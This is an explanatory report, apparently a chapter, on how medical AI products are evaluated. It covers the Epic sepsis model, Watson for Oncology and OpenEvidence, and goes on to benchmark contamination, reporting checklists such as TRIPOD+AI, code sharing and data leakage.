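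The patient-level test used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who didn't develop sepsis. Every hour, the prediction-level test took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at 3:00 a.m. and again at 9:00, and sepsis begins at noon. The patient-level test ignores the 3:00 score, which came more than eight hours before sepsis, and counts the patient as correctly flagged. The prediction-level test counts the 3:00 score as a false alarm and the 9:00 score as correct. Many hospitals also mute further alerts for some hours after each one to reduce interruptions for staff. With an eight-hour mute, the 3:00 alert would silence the 9:00 one, leaving only the false alarm.

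| | AUROC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 24 |
| Prediction level, with alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 | Not given |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour because it discards early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. The short stays of patients without sepsis (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis) add to the bias by giving the model few chances to raise a false alarm.

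The AUROC of 0.62 may understate how well version 2 performs. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours. Both studies used locally tuned models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so their model's score did not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The studies also applied Sepsis-3 differently. Tuttle and colleagues measured organ damage with a quick bedside score, while Wong and colleagues used the full version, which includes laboratory tests.

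Which approach is right depends on how a hospital uses the alert. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, it is correct if the patient eventually develops sepsis, and Wong and colleagues found that staff would handle 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one. If a nurse is expected to act on each alert as a warning of sepsis within 12 hours, the same scores at the same hospitals produce 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. For sepsis within four hours, the range is 24 to 69. A hospital therefore has to decide what it wants staff to do about an alert before it can judge whether the model is good enough.

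### The 2026 meta-analysis and patients' outcomes

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, combined the independent tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). They found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, these were the average AUROCs:

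| Model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration (unplanned intensive care or death) | 0.79 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's figures. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, they fell below Epic's reported range of uncertainty.

Epic replied that most of the studies were of its first-generation models and cited the study by Wong and colleagues as validation of the current one. The objection is fair because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before that paper appeared. But in the same month, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, compared with 95 using version 2, so the older results still applied to many patients. Wong and colleagues also warned of low positive predictive value and a heavy burden of alerts.

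There is little evidence on whether Epic's model leads to better care. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests it improved outcomes. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in the hospital with sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on version 1 than before. However, they identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then also diagnose 50 mild cases, of whom two die, the rate falls below 15% even though no lives were saved. Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

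A randomized trial avoids the problem of changing diagnoses because both groups come from the same period. MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department, showing a sepsis alert to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hiding it for others. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial and later on the 2026 validation, argued that studies of a score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals use it. The trial supports his argument, but it tested the alert and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the score.

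## AI assistants that advise clinicians: from Watson for Oncology to OpenEvidence

A hospital can check a sepsis alert against what later happened to the patient. Advice from clinical AI, such as which cancer treatment to choose or what research shows about a drug, is harder to check because experts often disagree about the right answer. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was the best-known early example of AI that gives such advice. The main current one is OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Both companies promoted their products largely by showing that the answers matched doctors' choices or an exam's answer key, but such matches are not evidence that patients do better.

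### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a version to advise cancer doctors. A doctor elsewhere entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It also showed relevant research.

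Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that Watson's recommendations came entirely from Sloan Kettering's doctors and that the articles on the screen were only background. The training ignored whether patients had lived or died, so the software learned which treatments these doctors preferred, not which ones worked best. The head of IBM's health division said that the amount of data in Watson removed any bias, but one of the lead trainers called the reliance on these doctors' preferences "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the best guide where no trial exists. That argument is reasonable, but some doctors who used the product thought they were getting a worldwide consultation.

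The training was also more limited than customers had reason to believe. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two presentations that an IBM deputy chief health officer gave to colleagues in mid-2017. One or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, patients the doctors had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without a statistician's advice. In February of that year, IBM's website still described a comparison with "thousands of historical cases".

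Sloan Kettering replied that the developers had started with real cases, but that old records reflect earlier standards of care, whereas invented patients can cover the newest treatments. This is a fair defence of the training method, but training on invented patients makes testing on real ones more important, because the invented patients may not resemble them.

In one example from the presentations, the software recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering believed the recommendation came from a system test and did not involve a real patient. The documents do not mention harm to anyone.

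### Why agreement with doctors proved little

Most of the published research on the product measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson and a hospital's own doctors chose the same treatment. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them, covering 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown of how Watson rated the treatment the doctors had chosen:

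| Watson's rating of the doctors' choice | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55% |
| For consideration | 29% |
| Not recommended | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 6% |

Most studies counted the first two rows as agreement, which gives 84%. Counting only the first row gives 55%. High agreement is easy to reach on the looser measure if the software marks many treatments as acceptable. For example, if it lists six options for a patient and colours four of them green or orange, a doctor who picked one of the six at random would agree with it two-thirds of the time.

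Agreement also varied with local practice. It reached 96.4% for lung cancer in one Indian study, but a Danish hospital found about 33% overall and decided not to buy the product. In China, cost was the main reason for disagreement in one review, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. These figures don't show whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed. Watson's agreement rate would have been low if it had been better than the local doctors, and high if it had copied their mistakes.

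According to STAT, an internal IBM presentation described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". It also warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company and damage its business, since the product was already on sale. When Scientific American's article appeared in 2017, no independent study had tested whether Watson for Oncology improved care.

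IBM told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and added national guidelines. These updates may have improved the software, but they also meant that any published agreement rate applied to an earlier version.

IBM shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020 (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). A separate Watson project at M.D. Anderson had already ended after four years and $62 million. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data and several health products to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

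### What OpenEvidence discloses

OpenEvidence is built on large language models and uses retrieval, which means it first searches a collection of medical literature and then writes an answer from what it finds, with links to the sources. American clinicians use it for free once the company has verified their licences. They asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on a study in *JAMA*. About 33% of the questions concerned treatment and 14% diagnosis.

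The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* notes that generative assistants often fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. They therefore usually have no public approval summary like AvertD's. Most of what outsiders know about OpenEvidence's design comes from the company.

In a January 2026 funding announcement, OpenEvidence described a central program that sends each question to one of several specialist models. It said it trained the system only on medical journals and medical data, but did not list the material or give the models' size. In September it introduced four named models. Osler, the new default, answers in about five seconds, Sackett in about 30 seconds, and Snow in about five minutes. Darwin, the most advanced, is available only to institutions and researchers who apply.

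OpenEvidence has content agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the American Medical Association and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, among others. In September 2026 it added a database of cancer mutations from Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had trained Watson, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Doctors can open the articles cited in an answer, and since July a feature called EvidenceGrade has rated the strength of that evidence (OpenEvidence, 2026). Watson's users could not trace a recommendation in this way. But OpenEvidence's users can't see which relevant articles the search missed. Librarians at Quinnipiac University's Netter Library listed how current its collection is as "Unknown" when they compared it with UpToDate, an older reference work that dates each entry and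 its last literature search.

The test results OpenEvidence has publicized are mainly exam scores. In July 2023 it announced a score above 90% on the US medical licensing exam, and in August 2025 it announced 100%, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports.

**Funding.** Advertising pays for OpenEvidence. Most of the money comes from drug companies, according to Vera Health, a competitor. OpenEvidence's investors, who include Google Ventures, Nvidia and the Mayo Clinic, valued it at $15 billion in September 2026, up from $1 billion in early 2025. Drug company advertising is a good reason to want independent tests, particularly of treatment advice, though it is not evidence that the answers are biased.

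### Two studies with opposite results

The most prominent independent test came from NYU Langone, a New York health system. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues first posted *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI assistant with the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models did better on two public tests, MedQA, which consists of questions in the style of the medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, in which graders score answers to health questions against a list of criteria.

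Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have trained on the public questions. Three AI models had also judged the answers, and such judges may favour answers that resemble their own. The team therefore added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians judged each answer, and the general models again did better.

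OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company alleged that the researchers had asked for a direct software connection to its system to help build a competing product, and that the paper came after it refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

A later preprint known as Real-POCQi found the reverse. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from another vendor, summarizes it, and Spichak describes the company's part in it:

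| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Real clinical questions | 100, based on physicians' queries | 620, all originally put to OpenEvidence |
| Physicians judging | 12 | 149, matched to the question's specialty |
| OpenEvidence's role | None | Helped design and run data collection, and paid the physicians |
| Better answers | General models | OpenEvidence |

Real-POCQi has the larger sample and better-matched judges. But doctors probably bring OpenEvidence the kinds of question they have found it good at, so a sample of its own queries may favour it. The company's involvement is also a larger conflict of interest than the one it alleged against NYU. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, pointed out a weakness in the NYU result, which is that general models write more fluently and can win over a judge even if their medical content is no better.

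Neither result is strong enough to show which kind of system gives better advice. Readers can't easily settle the question by rechecking the results, because the NYU team published its scoring rubric but only some of its 100 questions.

### Other evaluations of OpenEvidence

Chatbots sometimes invent references, so Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standardized prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is a very good result, but they did not check whether the cited articles supported what OpenEvidence had written, and a real article can still be about the wrong patients or have found the opposite.

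*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies published between 2024 and early 2026. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that guidelines answer, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Vera Health, a competitor, cites a November 2025 preprint that found about 34% accuracy on complex subspecialty cases. Vera Health has an obvious reason to choose that figure, but it fits the review's general finding.

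Companies can also publicize different findings from the same independent study. NOHARM, a test by Stanford and Harvard researchers, uses real consultation cases and more than 4,000 expert-reviewed clinical decisions. On July 20, 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) publicized the study's finding that physicians chose its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Eight days later, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that AMBOSS had ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence. Both claims can be true, because the tool physicians choose most often may not give the safest advice.

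The *JAMA* study of 271 million questions did not measure accuracy or effects on patients. Accuracy matters more because 35% to 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is less likely to notice a mistake. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company.

### OpenAI's assistant in Nairobi clinics

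*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI helped run, came closer to measuring the effect on care. It tested AI Consult, an assistant that the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must view the advice before continuing.

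The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI Consult assistant and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the clinics later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

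Employees of both Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the study, so it was not independent. The reviewers also worked from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better than it was. Still, the study reports which model the product ran on, how clinicians used it, how many mistakes they made with and without it, and that the benefit to patients remained unproven. OpenEvidence's published evaluations mostly grade answers in isolation. In a blog post quoted in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company acknowledges that developers should ultimately judge a clinical tool by whether it helps a physician make a better decision.

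OpenEvidence's advantage is that users can see the articles it cites in an answer. Neither OpenEvidence nor IBM, which developed Watson for Oncology, has released its model's weights, so outsiders can test each product only while its company keeps the same version running.

### The same question, different answers

A language model gives each possible next word a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks at random according to those probabilities. (The units are often parts of words.) A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. If only two words are possible and their scores differ by *d*, then at temperature *T*

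chance of the higher-scoring word = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

If a model is choosing between two doses and scores the correct one higher by 1, it writes the correct dose 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and almost 100% near zero. A low temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate, because a model that scores the wrong dose higher will then give it nearly every time.

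Many studies test a model on each question only once. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, a single test will probably show a correct answer, but about one in ten doctors who ask it would get a wrong one. Asking 20 times would reveal at least one error 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Answers from a retrieval system like OpenEvidence can also change without any change to the model, because the search finds an article published since the last test.

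### New models under old names

A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. OpenEvidence did so in September 2026, when it made Osler its default model. Evaluations published before then, including those on both sides of the NYU dispute, tested earlier versions.

General models change even faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026. Peer review takes months, so a model may have been replaced by the time a paper about it appears. The NYU team replaced the general models in its December preprint with newer ones before publication. But OpenEvidence's MedQA score was the same in both versions, which suggests that the team compared new general models with old OpenEvidence answers. That would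 be unfair to OpenEvidence if its product had improved in the meantime.

Imprecise model names also make a company's claims hard to interpret. OpenEvidence announced its perfect licensing-exam score in August 2025, yet a few months later the NYU team found that general models beat it on similar questions. The tests used different questions, and the August score may have come from a different model than the one doctors were using. An exact version name for each result would have made the discrepancy easier to explain.

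### Public questions as training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include a public test and its answers. This is called contamination, a form of data leakage. Outsiders usually can't rule it out without seeing the training data.

OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, condemned the NYU researchers for using public tests despite "the obvious data contamination issue". Weeks later, his company promoted Darwin with a perfect score on one of those tests, MedQA. His objection applies equally to that score. OpenEvidence says it trains only on medical material, but that doesn't rule out contamination, since exam questions are medical material.

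MedQA is also now too easy to separate the best models. According to TechTarget, these were the results on 660 questions:

| Model | Score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 |

Even if Darwin and Claude Fable 5 were equally likely to make a mistake, Claude would make both of their two combined errors one time in four. Darwin's lead over Claude is therefore no evidence of better medical knowledge. Doctors using the default product also did not get Darwin's answers.

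Researchers can avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private until the test is over. While the questions are secret, readers cannot check them, which was part of UpToDate's complaint about the NYU study. Publishing them afterward solves this, but later models may then train on them, so each new round of testing needs new questions.

### What a repeatable study records

Reporting guidelines for studies of language models now cover much of what a later team would need. For an assistant like OpenEvidence, the essential records are:

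- the version, including the exact model name and any mode the user selected, such as Osler or Snow;
- the date of every query, because the vendor may change the model or its sources without notice;
- the prompt, with the full wording, any earlier messages and any hidden instructions the researchers added;
- the settings, including temperature where users can control it, whether the model could search the web, and how many times the researchers asked each question;
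- the retrieved sources, ideally with the passages the model received;
- the full outputs, with each judge's score for each answer.

A model's full outputs are the most valuable item to have once the vendor has withdrawn it. Other physicians can regrade the saved answers, check them against the cited articles and recalculate the results. They would need a new test to learn how the current version answers.

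Hospitals may soon be able to collect such records themselves. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenEvidence would connect its product to hospitals' record systems for free. If the connection lets a hospital save each question and answer with the patient's record, its researchers could compare the advice with what doctors did and how patients fared, much as Michigan's researchers did with Epic's sepsis scores.

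## Reporting checklists for medical AI studies

A published test of a product like OpenEvidence is hard to interpret if the paper omits the model's version or the exact prompts. Reporting guidelines are meant to prevent such omissions by providing a checklist of what a paper on a given kind of study must state. Medical researchers had them long before AI became common, and since 2020 several groups have written versions for AI studies. Authors can follow these checklists without sharing data or code, and a thorough description does not mean the model is good.

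TRIPOD+AI is the guideline most relevant to products such as AvertD and the Epic Sepsis Model. It covers studies that build or test models that diagnose or predict a condition.

### How experts wrote TRIPOD+AI

The original TRIPOD checklist dates from 2015 and mainly suited regression models, such as version 1 of Epic's. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, describe how they replaced it. The work took five years and followed the usual steps for such guidelines:

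1. The organisers collected 65 candidate items from earlier checklists and from reviews of what published papers had left out.
2. In a 2021 survey, 170 people from 22 countries rated each item on a scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". An item passed if at least 70% called it desirable or essential.
3. In a second survey, 200 people saw the first round's ratings and voted on 59 items.
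4. Nine patients and members of the public commented on a draft.
5. In July 2022, 28 people met online, debated 17 items that were new, reworded or disputed, and voted on each.

The resulting checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. Expert voting can show which details specialists want to see in a paper, but not whether including them leads to better models. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) argue that guidelines should rest on more than expert opinion. The process is also slow. ChatGPT appeared less than five months after the final vote, and the guideline is aimed mainly at models that do not generate text.

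### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to state

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to describe where their training and test data came from, including the dates, the number and location of the centres, and how well the data represent the intended patients. A complete TRIPOD+AI report on AvertD would have shown whether the same clinics supplied both.

Study reports must also define the outcome, including how and when it was assessed. For the first Epic Sepsis Model, this would have meant publicly disclosing that sepsis was defined by a billing code and its onset by the time a clinician intervened. Another checklist item covers how and when each input was measured. Reporting this would have drawn attention to the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input.

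Under the item on missing values, authors report how they handled them and why they left out any data. These choices can change a result considerably. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients, and doctors order a lactate test for the 400 who worry them. Of those 400, 80 have sepsis, compared with 12 of the other 600. The true rate is 9.2%, but a team that drops everyone without a lactate result will test its model on a group with a rate of 20%. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would have a positive predictive value of 50% in that study and 29% in the whole department.

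Authors must name every performance measure they used and give each estimate with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the figure. They should also report these estimates and intervals for important groups of patients. AvertD's sensitivity outside addiction treatment centres was 71%, but because that figure came from only 41 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 85%.

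Separate items cover the availability of the data, the analysis code and the model. For the first two, authors only have to say what is available, so "the code is not available" is a complete answer, as it is under *Nature*'s rules. For the model, they must give enough detail for other people to make predictions for new patients, and state any restrictions on access. A programming interface is one accepted way to let others make predictions, so a company could comply and still keep its weights secret. That seems a sensible compromise, because external validation needs only the model's outputs.

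Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist does not measure quality or prescribe how to build a model. A team that tested its model on the same patients it had trained on could still comply by reporting that it did so. The checklist also applies only to papers, so it does not cover a company that publishes nothing.

### Guidelines for other kinds of study

| Guideline | Kind of study | Published | Content |
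|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | April 2024, replacing the 2015 version | 27 items |
| STARD-AI | Measuring how accurately a test detects a condition | September 2025 | 18 new or modified items, added to a 2015 checklist |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use in clinics | May 2022 | 17 items on AI and 10 general ones |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plan for a clinical trial | 2020 | Additions to a general checklist |
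| CONSORT-AI | Results of a clinical trial | 2020 | 11 items added to a 2010 checklist |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in medicine | January 2025 | 19 items |

Together, these guidelines cover a product's development from the laboratory to the clinic. Under STARD-AI, the newest, studies should report details of the datasets, the AI test and possible bias against groups of patients (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI focuses on safety and on how clinicians use the software. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that CONSORT-AI builds on the 2010 version of the general checklist for trials. That checklist was updated in 2025, so researchers reporting an AI trial now have to combine the older AI extension with the newer general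 checklist.

Language models need their own reporting guideline because the same question can produce different answers and because nobody can easily show that a model did not see the test questions in training (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*). The TRIPOD-LLM guideline has 14 items that apply to every language model study and others that depend on the task, and its authors plan to keep revising it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that many omitted details of the prompts and few shared code.

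### Standards closer to genomics

General medical checklists miss some problems that are common in genetics. The 2021 DOME (data, optimization, model and evaluation) recommendations cover machine learning in biology. Authors are asked to explain how they kept the training and test sets independent, which is difficult in biology because two proteins with different names can be nearly identical. They are also asked whether their model takes other programs' predictions as inputs and, if so, whether those programs were trained on the test data. This question applies to models such as Google DeepMind's AVI score, which uses AlphaMissense as an input.

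A separate standard from 2021, the Polygenic Risk Score Reporting Standards, covers scores that add up the effects of many variants:

score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃ + …

Each *n* is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) a person carries of a particular version of a variant, and each *w* is that version's weight. Under the standard, researchers should report the variants and weights, and are encouraged to deposit them in a public catalogue. Anyone who has DNA data can then use this list to calculate the score. The list has to show which version each weight applies to. For a variant with versions A and G and a weight of 0.3, a person with two copies of A gets 0.6 points if the weight applies to A and none if it applies to G.

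Under the polygenic standard, studies should also report the ancestry of the people in each dataset. TRIPOD+AI covers sociodemographic groups but does not mention genetic ancestry, although ancestry was the main reason geneticists doubted AvertD. AvertD would not meet the polygenic standard because its maker has named its 15 variants but not how the algorithm weighs them.

### Judging bias with PROBAST+AI

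A study can exclude half of its patients and still satisfy TRIPOD+AI if the paper reports the exclusion. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2019 version in March 2025, is a separate tool for judging whether the exclusion distorted the result. Readers or reviewers usually complete it, not the study's authors.

PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how it tested one. Both sets cover the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the first set to rate the model's quality and the second to rate the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low. They also judge whether the study applies to the patients they care about.

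Early PROBAST+AI ratings are poor. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis* of brain injury, a 2026 review, rated all ten prediction studies it assessed at high risk of bias. For seven of them, however, the reviewers could not tell whether the inputs were sound. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older tool partly because its reviewers expected PROBAST+AI ratings to mostly reflect missing information, not proven bias. Their concern is reasonable, but readers have little reason to trust a model if they cannot tell whether it is biased.

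### How completely papers report

Partheniadis and colleagues scored 53 papers on models that predict how covid-19 patients will fare. They judged the 22 machine-learning papers by TRIPOD+AI and counted an item only if the paper reported every part of it that applied. On average, the papers met 28.4% of the items:

| Item | Papers that fully reported it, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Ethical approval | 21 |
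| Limitations | 19 |
| Definition of the outcome | 8 |
| Availability of data | 7 |
| Availability of code | 7 |
| Sources of data | 5 |
| Handling of missing values | 2 |
| The full model | 1 |
| Reason for the sample size | 0 |
| Performance, with confidence intervals | 0 |

The papers did best on the items that are least informative about whether the model works. The other 31 papers used conventional statistics and met 38.1% of the original TRIPOD items, but the two groups' figures can't be compared fairly because they come from different checklists. Nearly all the papers appeared in 2020 or 2021, during the rush of the pandemic and years before TRIPOD+AI existed. The study therefore shows what information readers were missing, but it can't show how authors respond to the new guideline.

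Scores also depend heavily on who assigns them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) reports that 28 cancer studies adhered to 60% of TRIPOD+AI on average and that all 28 specified their model, whereas only one of the 22 covid-19 papers did. Some of that difference may be real, but a gap this large probably means that one team scored much more strictly. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make later studies easier to compare.

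Other recent reviews describe similar omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis in intensive care, covers 75 studies. Of these, 64 gave an AUROC or its equivalent, but only 38 reported calibration and three tested the model on new patients as they arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* reports that none of the joint replacement abstracts checked against four TRIPOD+AI criteria met all four, and fewer than one in five gave performance with a confidence interval.

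### How many papers share usable code

A large study of code sharing in this field covers 3,967 papers that built, updated or tested a prediction model and cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, found that 12.2% shared code. Another 40 links led to private pages, broken addresses or folders with no code in them. Applying the study's percentages to the code that the team could download gives these approximate counts:

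| | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 3,967 | 100% |
| Shared code in any form | 482 | 12.2% |
| Shared code that the team could download and examine | 380 | 9.6% |
| Also included data or a sample dataset | 141 | 3.6% |
| Also listed the required software with versions | 82 | 2.1% |

The last two rows are separate counts within the 380, so the number of papers that supplied both could be lower than either count. Without the software versions, an outsider may have to guess which versions will run the code. Only 3.9% of the 380 papers included automated tests, and about a third of the papers whose code used random numbers did not fix the seed.

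Sounack and colleagues did not try to run the code, but they cite a study that tried to run thousands of Python notebooks, documents that mix code with text, from biomedical papers. Only 5.3% ran from start to finish. GPT-5.2 did most of the reading for Sounack and colleagues and was less reliable on questions of judgement, such as whether the documentation was adequate. The rate of code sharing across medicine is probably lower than 12.2%, because authors who cite a reporting guideline are likely to care more than most about transparency. In cervical cancer, for example, *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* (2025) found available code for 6 of 153 studies.

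A further guideline, TRIPOD-Code, was still in development in 2026. It too will be a checklist, listing what authors should include if they choose to share their code. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, plan to cover software versions, licences and testing. They note that authors who cannot share patients' records can supply artificial data.

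### Whether journals' endorsement improves reporting

Few journals encourage authors to use these checklists. Only 4 of the 53 covid-19 papers appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD. Sixteen reported following it, but only seven included a completed checklist. Partheniadis and colleagues cite a survey in which about 20% of leading medical journals mentioned TRIPOD in their instructions to authors.

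Papers that follow a guideline tend to be more complete. In *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* (2024), the nine studies that said they had followed TRIPOD reported 16 to 19 of 20 items, while the median for all the studies was about 15. In 2025, 29.7% of the papers that cited TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited only the older TRIPOD, whose checklist has no item on code. The four journals with the highest code-sharing rates, all above 50%, also give authors guidance on sharing code.

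None of this shows that endorsement caused the improvement. Careful authors may be more likely both to cite the newest guideline and to share their code, and journals that attract computer scientists would have high rates of sharing under any rules. Better evidence would come from following the same journals before and after they adopted TRIPOD+AI, alongside similar journals that did not, but none of these studies does that. Sounack and colleagues argue that guidelines can change what authors do, citing a before-and-after study of a surgical journal that made reporting guidelines mandatory, though that study was not about AI.

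### How common data leakage is

In their 2023 review, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The rate varies widely among the reviews it lists:

| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with errors |
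|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 (56%) |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 (71%) |
| Molecular biology, 2022 | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 (26%) |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) |

The error in the genomics papers was choosing the model's inputs before setting the test patients aside. Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes, none related to the disease. About 500 will differ by chance between sick and healthy participants at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the researchers pick those genes using everyone's data, the same chance differences are present in the test patients, and the model appears to work. If they pick the genes using only the training patients, the differences will mostly vanish in the test patients, and the model will do no better than guessing.

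These figures do not show how common leakage is in medical AI overall. Researchers tend to look for errors where they already suspect them, which pushes the rates up. But most papers have never been checked, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the total of about 650 is a vast underestimate. They also use a broader definition of leakage, which includes test patients who do not represent the people a claim is about. Moons and colleagues use the term only when development data end up in the test data. By that definition, a model that uses billing codes from after discharge has a different fault.

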